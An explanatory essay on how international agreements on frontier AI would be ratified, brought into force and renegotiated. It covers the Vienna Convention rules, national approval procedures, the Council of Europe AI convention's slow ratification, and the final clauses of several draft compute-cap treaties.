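# Ratifying international agreements on frontier AI, and renegotiating them after a refusal

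## How a treaty comes to bind a state

As of December 2026, no binding treaty limits frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The only AI treaty drafted to be legally binding, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, does not limit what developers may build. In September 2026, 22 political leaders endorsed a nonbinding call for international oversight of frontier models. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists neither the United States nor China among the call's backers. Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister suggested a UN framework convention, according to Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026). Trager (2026), an Oxford scholar of AI governance writing in *Foreign Affairs*, sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between the United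 States and China on the pace of development.

Most large treaties bind a state only after it ratifies them, even if its government has already signed. A state ratifies a treaty by declaring to the other parties that it accepts the treaty's obligations. Its government normally needs approval at home first. In the United States this comes from two thirds of the Senate, in China from a committee of the legislature, and in a few European countries sometimes from the voters. Any of these groups can reject the treaty, and most of the people in them took no part in negotiating it.

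On many subjects, a treaty can still work if one country refuses to ratify it. A convention on child abduction, for example, works between the countries that join. A refusal would do more damage to a treaty limiting frontier AI, because the leading developers are mainly in the United States and China, and neither country has much reason to restrain its own companies while the other's continue. If the US Senate refused, the treaty would probably lose China too, even if Beijing had already approved it. The treaty's prospects therefore depend heavily on which bodies vote, what majority they need, and how many ratifications the treaty requires before it takes effect.

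### From negotiation to entry into force

The general rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which is itself a treaty. (The United States signed it in 1970 and has never ratified it, though American officials treat much of it as customary law, the unwritten rules that grow out of what states consistently do.)

Negotiators first have to agree on a text. Adoption, the formal act that closes the drafting, requires the consent of every state that took part, but at an international conference two thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority picks another rule (article 9). Adoption creates no duty to carry out the treaty. Only the procedural clauses apply from that day, including those on ratification, reservations and entry into force (article 24), because they govern steps that come before the treaty is in force.

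Signature usually comes next. States can express their consent to be bound through signature, an exchange of documents, ratification, acceptance, approval, accession or any other means they agree on (article 11). A signature alone can bind a state if the treaty provides for it or the negotiators clearly meant it to (article 12), and two governments can bind themselves by exchanging documents (article 13). Governments usually sign treaties among many states subject to ratification, which the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* calls simple signature. A state that has signed on those terms does not yet have a duty to do what the treaty requires.

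Even before a treaty binds it, a signatory must refrain under article 18 from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. If a treaty capped the compute (the computing power used to train or run AI models, usually counted in operations) that a developer may use in one training run, a signatory would not yet have to enforce the cap or let inspectors in. But if its government sponsored a crash program to finish a run far above the cap before the treaty took effect, the other signatories could argue that it had defeated the treaty's purpose. Lawyers would dispute that claim, because article 18 does not list the acts it forbids. A signatory can also end the duty by making clear that it will not become a party, as the United States did in 2002 with a letter about the International Criminal Court.

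After signing, a government seeks approval at home, under rules that international law leaves almost wholly to each state. Signing subject to ratification gives it time to win that approval and pass any laws it will need, in general with no deadline, according to the United Nations guide. A parliament's vote to approve a treaty, which newspapers often call ratification, does not by itself change anything between states. The state takes on the obligations only when its government signs an instrument of ratification and delivers it (articles 14 and 16), and the government can still choose not to do so after winning the vote. Under a treaty among many states, the instrument goes to the depositary, the state or organization that keeps the treaty and its paperwork. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 550 treaties.

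Acceptance and approval are other names for ratification and have the same legal effect. A state that never signed can usually join by accession, which requires only depositing an instrument (article 15). A state can consent to part of a treaty only if the treaty allows it or the other contracting states agree (article 17).

A government that ratifies a treaty without the required approval at home risks binding the state anyway. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not use its own law to justify breaking a treaty (article 27). It can seldom escape by showing that its government lacked the authority to ratify, because the violation must have been manifest and concerned a domestic rule of fundamental importance (article 46). A president's ratification of a treaty that the Senate had voted down might meet this test, but a missed filing date would not.

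The last step is entry into force, when the treaty begins to bind the states that have ratified it. States can also agree on provisional application, which means applying all or part of a treaty before then (article 25). This is useful for a technology that changes from month to month. Unless the states have agreed otherwise, any of them can quickly end its provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. But a legislature may resent obligations that begin before it has voted.

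### What it takes to start a treaty

If the text is silent, every negotiating state must consent before the treaty enters into force. That default has never applied to any treaty deposited with the Secretary-General, because universal participation is so hard to get, according to the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for drafters. Negotiators write a clause instead, and there are three main kinds:

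- A count of states: the treaty starts after a fixed number of ratifications, such as the 40 that the 2003 tobacco convention required.
- A list of named states: the treaty starts only after every state on the list has ratified, as with the 44 in the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty.
- A share of the regulated activity: the treaty starts once the ratifying states account for a set portion of it, such as two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of ozone-depleting substances in the Montreal Protocol.

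Drafters can combine these conditions. The Montreal Protocol also needed eleven ratifications. Most treaties add a waiting period of thirty days to twelve months so that governments can prepare their laws.

The entry-into-force clause determines which states can veto the treaty. If it requires only a certain number of ratifications, no state has a veto as long as enough others ratify, but the treaty may then start without the states that matter most. If it lists states that must ratify, each of them has a veto, however small its part in the regulated activity. If it requires ratifying states to account for at least *T* percent of that activity, a state can block the treaty alone when its own share exceeds 100 − *T* percent. The Montreal Protocol set its threshold at two thirds of consumption, so any state with more than a third could have blocked it. A state with 60 percent of the world's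 AI compute would hold a veto under any threshold above 40 percent.

Drafters can require particular states to ratify a treaty before it enters into force, since the treaty may be pointless without them. The ILO's *Final provisions of Conventions*, a drafting guide from the UN's labor agency, reserves lists of required states for cases where the aim is to bring in a minimum number of the countries most directly concerned. Such conditions normally delay entry into force, according to the United Nations handbook on final clauses.

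A share clause also needs figures that everyone accepts. The Montreal Protocol never defined "estimated global consumption", so the Secretary-General announced its entry into force only after receiving confirmation, based on information from the parties, that the ratifications exceeded the threshold. The protocol still took effect on schedule on January 1, 1989. Shares of compute would be harder to establish, because companies and governments guard the details of their data centers and there is no official world total.

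Negotiators can soften a demanding entry-into-force clause by adding a fallback. The 2001 cocoa agreement set separate shares that exporting and importing countries had to reach before it took effect. If they fell short, the governments that had already committed could meet and put the agreement into force among themselves, in whole or in part. An AI treaty could use the same fallback to let willing states begin without a holdout, though they might not want to if the holdout were the United States or China.

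### Who approves at home

Approval rules for important treaties differ widely. Lesser agreements often need only a decision by the government.

| | Body that votes | Majority | Referendum possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Senate | Two thirds of senators present | No |
| China | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | More than half of all members | No |
| European Union | Council (member governments) and, for most major treaties, the European Parliament | Council: usually 55% of states with 65% of the population, sometimes unanimity; Parliament: majority of votes cast | Not EU-wide; member states may hold their own on mixed agreements |
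| United Kingdom | No approving vote; either House may object | Simple majority to object | Only if Parliament legislates for one |
| Denmark | Folketing (parliament) | Simple majority; five sixths of all members if the treaty transfers powers to an international body | Yes; binding if a transfer of powers wins a simple majority but falls short of five sixths |
| Ireland | Dáil (lower house), if the treaty involves a charge on public funds | Simple majority | Yes; binding, and required if the treaty needs a constitutional amendment |
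| Switzerland | Both chambers of parliament | Simple majority in each | Yes; for many treaties on request by 50,000 voters or eight cantons, and automatic for joining collective security or supranational bodies |

A mixed agreement is a treaty that both the European Union and each of its member states must approve, so its entry into force can depend on more than two dozen national procedures as well as the EU's own.

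#### China

China's *Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties* (1990) divides treaty-making among three institutions. The State Council, China's central government, negotiates and concludes treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a smaller body that does most of the legislature's work between its annual sessions, decides whether to ratify them. The President then ratifies in accordance with that decision.

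Only treaties covered by article 7 take this route. They include political treaties (such as treaties of friendship and peace), agreements on territory, agreements on extradition and judicial assistance, any text that conflicts with Chinese law, and any agreement whose parties have agreed that it needs ratification. The last category would include almost any serious AI treaty. After signature, the Foreign Ministry, alone or with another department, submits the text to the State Council, which examines it and refers it to the Standing Committee. If the committee agrees, the President signs the instrument of ratification, the foreign minister countersigns it, and the ministry deposits it. Agreements outside article 7 go no higher than the State Council.

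These votes are fairly routine. At one closing meeting on August 28, 2026, the committee ratified an extradition treaty with Hungary, adopted a healthcare security law and approved a new minister, according to Xinhua's *China passes healthcare security law, appoints civil affairs minister, ratifies extradition treaty* (2026). The more important decision probably comes earlier, because regulations announced in November 2022 require officials to report treaties that touch vital national interests, including security and the economy, to the Communist Party's Central Committee before China concludes them. China would therefore most likely refuse an AI treaty privately, before signing it, while the United States would refuse one publicly, after signing it.

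The procedure looks stable for now. None of the 34 bills up for deliberation in the NPC Standing Committee's 2026 legislative plan is a revision of the 1990 law. The plan does list the "healthy development" of AI among the subjects on which officials should start research and drafting.

#### The United Kingdom

In Britain, the government may ratify a treaty without Parliament's approval, unless Parliament objects in time. The *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* wrote into law the Ponsonby Rule, a convention that governments had followed since 1924. A minister publishes the treaty and lays a copy before both Houses. Parliament then has 21 sitting days to object, a little over five weeks if it sits four days a week. If neither House passes a resolution against ratification in that time, the government may ratify the treaty.

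UK Parliament's guide *Treaty* explains that the effect of an objection depends on which House makes it. If only the unelected House of Lords objects, a minister can lay a statement giving reasons and ratify anyway. If the elected House of Commons objects, the minister's statement starts a second period of 21 sitting days, in which the Commons can object again. The minister may lay further statements, and each one starts another such period, so the Commons can delay ratification for as long as it keeps objecting.

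In exceptional cases, a minister may certify that the government will ratify a treaty without following this procedure. The Act does not define "exceptional". According to procedural notes by UK Parliament, the only restriction is that a minister cannot do this once either House has voted against the treaty. A government that regarded an AI agreement as urgent could plausibly use this power.

*Our Parliament has little influence over UK treaties*, an opinion piece in PoliticsHome, describes Britain as an international outlier and calls for reform. The criticism is fair as it applies to the 2010 Act, because the Commons can object to a treaty only if members of the governing majority vote against their own ministers. But a treaty cannot change British domestic law by itself. If an AI agreement obliged Britain to license training runs or inspect data centers, the government would probably need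 an act of Parliament to do so, and the Commons could vote down the bill.

### Referendums and quorums

A binding referendum is a popular vote whose result the authorities must follow. After an advisory referendum, they must consider the result but may depart from it. A government may still follow an advisory result for political reasons, as the British government did after the 2016 vote to leave the European Union, although the law did not require it to.

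Some countries also set a minimum level of participation or support for referendums. A turnout quorum is the minimum share of eligible voters who must take part for the referendum to count. An approval quorum is the minimum share of all eligible voters who must vote for one side for that side to prevail. The two can give opposite results. In a country with 10 million eligible voters and a turnout quorum of 30 percent, a referendum in which 2.9 million people vote fails for lack of turnout, even if 2.5 million of them reject the treaty. If 3.1 million vote and 1.6 million reject it, the rejection stands. Under an approval quorum of 25 percent, the first rejection would stand and the second would fail, because rejection would need at least 2.5 million votes. A turnout quorum also gives people who expect to lose a reason not to vote.

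Denmark uses an approval quorum for its binding votes on transfers of power. A "no" prevails only if it wins a majority of those voting and comes from at least 30 percent of all eligible voters. Switzerland has neither a turnout quorum nor an approval quorum, but some of its referendums require a double majority, of the national vote and of the cantons.

### What the parties can do after a refusal

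When one state refuses, the others can go on without it, if the entry-into-force clause lets them, or they can offer it something. From the lightest to the heaviest, the usual offers are these:

1. An interpretive declaration is a statement of how a state, or all the parties, understand a provision. The text stays as it is and nobody has to ratify again. A declaration that all the parties agree on carries real weight, because anyone interpreting the treaty later must take it into account (article 31 of the Vienna Convention).
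2. A reservation is a state's unilateral statement that excludes or changes the legal effect of a provision for itself. The state makes it when signing or ratifying, and may not do so if the treaty forbids it or if it would be incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose (article 19). It cuts both ways: the other parties get the same release in their dealings with the reserving state (article 21).
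3. An opt-out exempts one state from part of the treaty with the agreement of the others, either in the original text or in a later legal instrument.
4. An added protocol is a further treaty attached to the first, often containing guarantees for the state that refused. It binds only the states that consent to it, so some or all of them may have to go back to their parliaments.
5. An amended text changes the treaty itself. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a party that does not accept the amendment keeps its obligations under the old version (article 40), and two versions can then operate side by side.
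6. A new treaty starts the whole process over, and every body that approved the old one gets another chance to refuse.

Governments like the lighter tools because they leave existing ratifications in place, and are sometimes tempted to present a heavier tool as a lighter one. But a statement that purports to change what a provision requires of the state making it is legally a reservation, even if the state calls it a "declaration" or "understanding". If the treaty bans reservations, the Secretary-General will refuse a ratification that plainly contains one, as the United Nations *Treaty Handbook* sets out.

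Reservations would be especially difficult in an AI agreement among a few powers. Under article 20 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a reservation needs every party's acceptance when only a few states negotiated the treaty and each consented on the understanding that all would apply the whole of it. A mutual cap on training runs looks like such a treaty. If the Senate made its consent conditional on a reservation exempting military models, China would have to accept the exemption before the United States could join on those terms.

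If a treaty is changed by adding a protocol or by anything more substantial, other governments that have already won approval for it will probably have to seek approval again. Under Article 19 of China's treaty law, an amendment goes through the same procedure as the original treaty, so a change made to satisfy the US Senate would need a second vote in Beijing.

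## The Council of Europe convention on AI: many signatures, one ratification

The only binding AI treaty so far is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that includes all 27 European Union (EU) countries but is separate from the EU. By June 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, but only the EU had ratified it, on May 15. The convention is not in force because it needs five ratifications.

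The convention should be easy to ratify because it requires little of governments that already protect human rights, and because no single state can block its entry into force.

### A text loosened to keep the United States in the talks

The Council of Europe began studying the idea of an AI convention in 2019 and set up a negotiating committee in 2022. All the Council's members took part, along with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, but not China. The European Commission and the United States dominated the talks, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews. The Commission was still working out the EU's AI Act, and it slowed the talks until the EU's governments gave it a mandate in November 2022. Serious bargaining began in spring 2023.

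The hardest question was whether the treaty should cover private companies. Early drafts applied to both public and private activities. The Biden administration wanted to cover only governments' own use of AI, because Congress had not settled how to regulate companies and American negotiators did not want to act before Congress did. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom also pressed for flexibility. Javadi argues in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI* that the United States might have left the talks without an opt-out for the private sector.

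The Europeans had little to lose by giving way, because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU whatever the treaty required. Hoxtell reports that the Commission and many EU governments, including those of Germany and France, preferred a loose treaty with many members to an ambitious one with few. Campaign groups such as Access Now warned that the treaty could become a declaration of principles with little binding force.

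The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on May 17, 2024, and opened it for signature in Vilnius on September 5. Ten parties signed that day: the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Norway, Iceland, Moldova, Georgia, Andorra and San Marino. Eunews reported that the organization's secretary general hoped ratifications would follow quickly. Instead, more parties signed: Montenegro, Canada, Japan, Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Ukraine, Uruguay, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia and North Macedonia. Albania signed on June 15, 2026, bringing the total to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026).

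### How little it asks of frontier developers

Parties to the convention must keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, they have to assess risks and give people a way to challenge decisions in which AI played a large part. Each government largely decides how to meet these duties. Under article 3, the duties apply only loosely, or not at all, to much of what frontier developers do (Council of Europe, 2024).

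A party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Those measures can be voluntary and need not include new laws, according to the Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report. A government could therefore argue that it meets its duty to address a frontier developer's risks by relying largely on the developer's own safety commitments.

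The convention also exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption probably covers most training runs, however large. Once a developer releases a model, it should in principle comply with the convention, and the explanatory report extends this requirement to the model's design and development, but by then the model has already been trained. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the exemption covers a model that a company uses only in-house.

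The convention does not cover national defense. A party also doesn't have to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out, though these must still respect international law. A government could use this exemption to keep a frontier project for its intelligence agencies outside the convention, but any civilian uses of the same system would still be covered.

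Two duties are more relevant to frontier AI. Parties must exchange information "as appropriate" about significant risks to human rights, including risks that arise in research, despite the research exemption. They must also assess whether some uses of AI call for a ban or a moratorium. But the convention does not cap compute or capabilities, require licenses for training runs, or provide for data center inspections. Hoxtell expects the exemptions for companies and national security to limit its effect even on the human rights problems it was written to address.

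Tightening the convention later would be hard, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. The parties could instead add a separate protocol on frontier models. China could join only after the convention was in force, and only if invited with the parties' unanimous consent, so the convention is a poor starting point for limits that both the United States and China would have to accept.

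### Four ratifications short

Under article 30, five signatories must ratify the convention before it can enter into force, and at least three of them must be member states of the Council of Europe. Once this condition is met, the convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed.

The EU's ratification counts toward the five required ratifications, because the clause refers to "signatories" and the EU is one. But the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so the treaty still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. The other could come from any signatory, such as Japan.

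Suppose that Norway, Moldova and Switzerland ratified early in 2027 and Japan deposited the fifth ratification on March 10. The three-month waiting period would end on June 10, and the treaty would take effect on July 1, 2027, for those four states and the EU. If Canada had ratified instead of Switzerland, only two of the five ratifications would be from member states, and the treaty would not take effect until another member state ratified. States that ratify later have their own waiting period. If Britain ratified on August 20, the treaty would bind it from December 1.

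The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an official record of signatures and ratifications, still listed only one ratification, the EU's, on October 23, 2026. Even if four more signatories had ratified the next day, the waiting period would have kept the treaty from entering into force before February 1, 2027.

Some websites nevertheless report that the treaty took effect in November 2025. For example, an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), a news story on the site of the auditing company BABL AI, gives November 1, 2025, as the start date and lists the United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova among the states that had ratified. None of them had, and France has not signed. The treaty would have needed its fifth ratification in July 2025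 to start on that date, but the change log in the Dutch Treaty Database shows no ratifications before the EU's in May 2026.

The Council of Europe may have added to the confusion by listing the EU under "Parties" on its website. In treaty law, a party is normally a state for which the treaty is already in force.

### How the EU ratified it

The EU needed 20 months, even though it already had a law that met the treaty's requirements. Its governments approved signature in August 2024, with 24 delegations voting in favor, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2024). The Commission proposed ratification in June 2025. The European Parliament gave its required consent on March 11, 2026, by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its official file, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

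The member governments gave final approval on April 21, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). They could act by qualified majority, so no single government had a veto. The EU deposited its instrument on May 15 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

Under EU law, the Union alone may conclude a treaty that could affect its common rules, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) argued that the convention overlaps heavily with the AI Act. The governments agreed that only the EU should become a party, so the convention was not a mixed agreement and did not need 27 national ratifications, any of which could have failed.

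It also made the treaty harder to start. All 27 EU countries are members of the Council of Europe, so any three of them could have met the condition on member states if they had been free to ratify. That leaves 19 members, of which 15 have signed. (The other four are Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey.)

A future agreement on frontier AI might not follow the same procedure. The governments stated in their decision that they would judge the division of powers separately for each later AI treaty. National security remains the responsibility of each EU country, so an agreement that covered military or intelligence projects could well be mixed.

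#### The declaration on private companies

Each party must declare which of the two options it will use for private companies. The EU chose the stricter one and will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies that market, supply or use AI systems in the Union. This adds little or nothing to what companies must already do, because the governments decided to implement the convention exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law.

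Norway has also chosen to apply the obligations to companies, while Ukraine opted for "other appropriate measures". The treaty offers this choice, so these declarations are not reservations. The only reservation it allows is for federal states whose central governments cannot impose some of the obligations on their regions. A party can amend its declaration at any time, so a later government could switch to the looser option without leaving the treaty.

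### Why nobody else has ratified

Two years is not unusually slow for a treaty of this kind. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime also needed five ratifications, including three from member states. It opened for signature in November 2001 and took effect in July 2004, 31 months later. The AI convention has been open for 27 months. To take effect as quickly, it would need the four remaining ratifications before the end of December 2026.

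Ordinary domestic procedure explains part of the delay. After North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its next steps were a legal analysis and work to align national law with the treaty, according to the news site Meta.mk. Britain must lay the treaty before Parliament, and Switzerland has yet to ratify but plans to. Procedure can easily explain the delay among the four states that have signed since December 2025, but it is a weaker explanation for the eight Council of Europe members that signed in 2024.

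Some governments may also be reluctant to start the treaty's monitoring body, the Conference of the Parties. Once the treaty is in force, each party will have to report to the conference, within two years of joining, on what it has done. The conference cannot punish anyone, and its recommendations are not binding. But over time it could build shared expectations about how governments should regulate AI, and some governments would rather stay free to regulate as they choose.

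The EU's plan to seek 27 votes at the conference, one for each member country, may not help. If the treaty started with the EU and four other parties with one vote each, the EU would hold 27 of the 31 votes. If the EU cannot get 27 votes, the Commission is supposed to propose that the member countries join the treaty as well.

But a government that worries about the monitoring body has a good reason to ratify early. The parties must adopt the conference's rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty entering into force, so any founding party could object to the EU's 27 votes. A state that joined later would have to accept whatever rules the others had agreed.

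Competition may also discourage ratification. Governments increasingly treat AI as part of industrial strategy and national security, and they hesitate to accept limits before their rivals do. That could influence Britain, Japan or Israel, but it hardly explains San Marino or Moldova, which have no frontier developers to protect. The treaty would also burden companies very little, because it accepts voluntary measures and exempts most research. If competition does hold governments back from a treaty this mild, a cap on training runs would be much less likely to be ratified.

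The change in American policy also matters, though less directly. The Biden administration signed the convention four months before it left office. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, and the next month the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. It remains a signatory, but early ratification looks very unlikely.

The treaty can enter into force without the United States, but it is less valuable to the other signatories without US ratification, and governments that wanted a common standard with the United States have less reason to ratify quickly. Negotiators weakened the rules on companies largely to keep the United States involved, but so far it has signed the treaty without ratifying it.

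#### Does signing bring enough of the benefit?

Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, offers a more general explanation, which the Hungarian business site Portfolio summarized in September 2026. He calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a binding treaty but for now works mostly as a signal. A government that signs can present itself as a supporter of the first binding AI treaty and of regulation based on human rights, without having to change its laws immediately. If it mainly wanted the reputation, it already has much of that without ratifying.

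Some of the evidence fits. The EU, the only signatory to ratify, already had the AI Act and so had almost nothing to change. Several other signatories, including Albania, Moldova and Ukraine, are candidates for EU membership and so have a reason to show the EU that they share its approach.

Other evidence fits Jimoh's argument less well. If signing greatly improved a government's reputation and had almost no drawbacks, nearly every eligible government should have signed. Apart from the 27 EU countries, 31 parties could have done so (the other 19 Council of Europe members, the 11 non-member states that joined the talks, and the EU itself). Ten have not, including Australia, Mexico and Turkey. Either the gain is small or signing has more drawbacks than the argument suggests. Ratifying should also improve a government's reputation, especially if it is the first to ratify, and under such a flexible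 treaty it should have few additional drawbacks.

Slow procedure would also produce 21 signatures and one ratification, so the count alone cannot show whether Jimoh's explanation is right. If most of the eight Council of Europe members that signed in 2024 ratify in the next year or two, procedure was probably the main obstacle. If they still have not begun the process at home by 2028, Jimoh's explanation will look much stronger.

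## Draft agreements to limit frontier AI

The Council of Europe convention does not restrict training runs, and the agreements that would do so exist only as drafts. These drafts cover caps, chip inspections and penalties in far more detail than how a country would join. Of three full treaty texts from 2023 to 2025, only the oldest sets the number of countries that must ratify it before it takes effect, which is two. The other two texts have no clause on ratification, entry into force or reservations.

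Governments have so far avoided the problem of ratification by making commitments that don't require it. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither agreed to any limits.

### Two drafts to prevent superintelligence

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants governments to stop companies from building superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American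 and Chinese inspectors on site. Governments would also have to move every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into monitored facilities and restrict research that makes training more efficient.

A similar proposal, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft treaty has the same kinds of limits and often the same wording, but a new international agency would make the decisions instead of the United States and China. Its drafters write that they are "not well-versed in international law" and that governments should negotiate the real text.

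MIRI's *Summary* of the 2025 agreement covers all fifteen articles, none of which deals with ratification, entry into force or reservations. The book's draft also ends with its article on withdrawal. Yet important deadlines depend on the date of entry into force. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, governments have 120 days from that date to find and move their chips. Any further training of a model that already exists on that date counts as "post-training", which has a lower cap of 10²³ operations. A developer who knew the date could rush to finish a very large training run the day before and keep using the model.

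If negotiators didn't add a rule for when the treaty takes effect, the Vienna Convention's default would apply, and the treaty would start only once every negotiating state had consented to be bound. That would work well enough if the United States and China negotiated alone, since each would insist on a veto anyway, but if forty countries took part, any one of them could block the treaty. The drafts also leave open whether a signature is enough to bind a state, which could determine whether some legislatures vote on the treaty at all. They don't specify whether a government could attach a reservation, such as an exemption for its military models.

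Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as a party to a treaty among states. Both drafts suggest an arrangement like the one Taiwan has for nuclear weapons. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts international inspections under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under a similar arrangement, Taiwan's commitment would be essential to the AI treaty but would not count toward its entry into force.

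Slow ratification would also weaken the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. Suppose governments signed a cap of 10²⁴ operations and then took 27 months to ratify it, which is how long the Council of Europe convention has been open for signature. By then, a training run at the cap would produce a model that would have needed about twelve times as much compute when the treaty was signed. The treaty's limits on research are meant to slow this progress, but they would not bind anyone before the treaty took effect. Negotiators could apply the treaty provisionally or set the cap only when the treaty takes effect.

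#### What a refusal would cost

Both drafts put heavy pressure on countries that stay out. Only parties could own or run AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. If a country outside the treaty seemed about to build superintelligence, any party could take "protective actions" against it, starting with sanctions and ending, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes.

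The threatened penalties would give a parliament in a medium-sized country a strong reason to approve a treaty like this, even if it disliked the text. They would do little to persuade the US Senate or the Chinese leadership, because they would be credible only if both countries were already enforcing them. The threats also have a weak legal basis. A treaty cannot create obligations for a state that has not consented (article 34 of the Vienna Convention), so the drafters rely on the right of self-defense in the UN Charter. Many international lawyers would dispute that this right covers an attack on a data center before any armed attack has occurred.

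#### Changing the text and leaving the treaty

The drafts differ most on how they can be amended. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, an amendment takes effect when the Executive Council agrees unanimously, and at first the council's only members are the United States and China. The other parties may suggest changes but have no vote. A Canadian or Japanese parliament would therefore be approving a text that two foreign governments could later change.

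The book's draft gives every party a veto over amendments. A third of the parties must support an amendment before it is formally considered, and then all of them must accept it. If the agency's council recommends the amendment, however, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. This deadline would be awkward for governments that need a parliamentary vote to accept an amendment, and some might reject one simply to gain time.

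Neither draft requires an amendment to change the training cap. The head of the technical staff can change it immediately for 30 days if waiting would be a security risk, and the council then decides whether to keep the change. In Scher and colleagues' draft, either the United States or China can block keeping it. In the book's draft, a majority of council members present and voting is enough. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, who have no vetoes there. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could tighten the cap on American companies against American opposition.

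That would let the book's agency keep up with the technology but make the treaty harder to ratify. In Denmark, for example, giving an international body this power could trigger the five-sixths rule. The US Senate would probably object even more strongly. The United States and China would find the version by Scher and colleagues easier to approve, but almost every other country would find it harder.

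Both drafts have unlimited duration and let a party leave on 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests, wording borrowed from arms control treaties. But during those 12 months, the departing state would have to give up or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and it could still face protective actions after leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond what they found in earlier treaties. The United States would lose most of its AI industry by withdrawing, so the right to withdraw would not reassure a senator worried about being trapped in the agreement.

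Scher and colleagues expect that governments would split the subject among several agreements. A legislature could then approve a register of chips, for example, and reject the limits on research. This would lower the risk that a single vote defeats every measure, but the agreements depend on each other. A cap on compute without limits on research would lose much of its effect within a few years.

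### The compute cap of 2023

An older and shorter draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), has the most complete final clauses. It proposed banning AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ operations to develop and regulating those above 10²¹. It would also have banned human-level AI, regardless of the compute needed.

Any state could sign the treaty and then ratify, accept or approve it, and the UN Secretary-General would be its depositary. It would take effect 60 days after the second ratification. If San Marino and Andorra were the first two to ratify, the cap would bind only them. That would be harmless, but with the treaty already in force, the United States could be bound 30 days after ratifying while China was still deciding whether to ratify. The two governments could avoid this by depositing their instruments on the same day. A clause requiring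 both ratifications before the treaty took effect would protect them without such an arrangement.

Miotti's draft has no clause on amendment or reservations. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the caps, but the draft has no procedure for adopting a new one. It leaves later adjustments to an international agency whose creation the parties would still have to negotiate. Until the agency existed, a new cap would probably need an amendment. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, the amendment would bind only the parties that accepted it, so one country could stay at 10²⁴ operations while another moved down to 10²³.

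| | Ratification and entry into force | Reservations | Amendment | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | No clause | No clause | Consensus of the Executive Council (at first the United States and China) | 12 months' notice; must give up large chip clusters |
| If Anyone Builds It | No clause | No clause | Acceptance by all parties, or no rejection within 90 days if the council recommends it | 12 months' notice; must give up large chip clusters |
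| Miotti | 60 days after the second ratification | No clause | No clause; yearly review of the caps | 6 months' notice, with reasons |

*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), published by the legal site Just Security, supports limits without starting from a treaty text. It argues that constraints on developing and releasing frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited. If that is right, one common reason for refusing to ratify, that the other side could cheat unnoticed, no longer holds.

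### How an agreement should end

Legislators who are unsure about a treaty will want to know how their country can leave it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a paper for a machine learning workshop in July, examines this question for an agreement that caps training compute. The paper assumes that the NATO countries and China have joined, that a few countries with some ability to build frontier AI have not, and that the parties cannot remotely shut down each other's data centers.

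None of the earlier treaties Finke surveyed, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, lists conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Their provisions on ending mostly cover states that want to leave early. An AI agreement needs such conditions, because most of its supporters want development to resume once it is safe enough.

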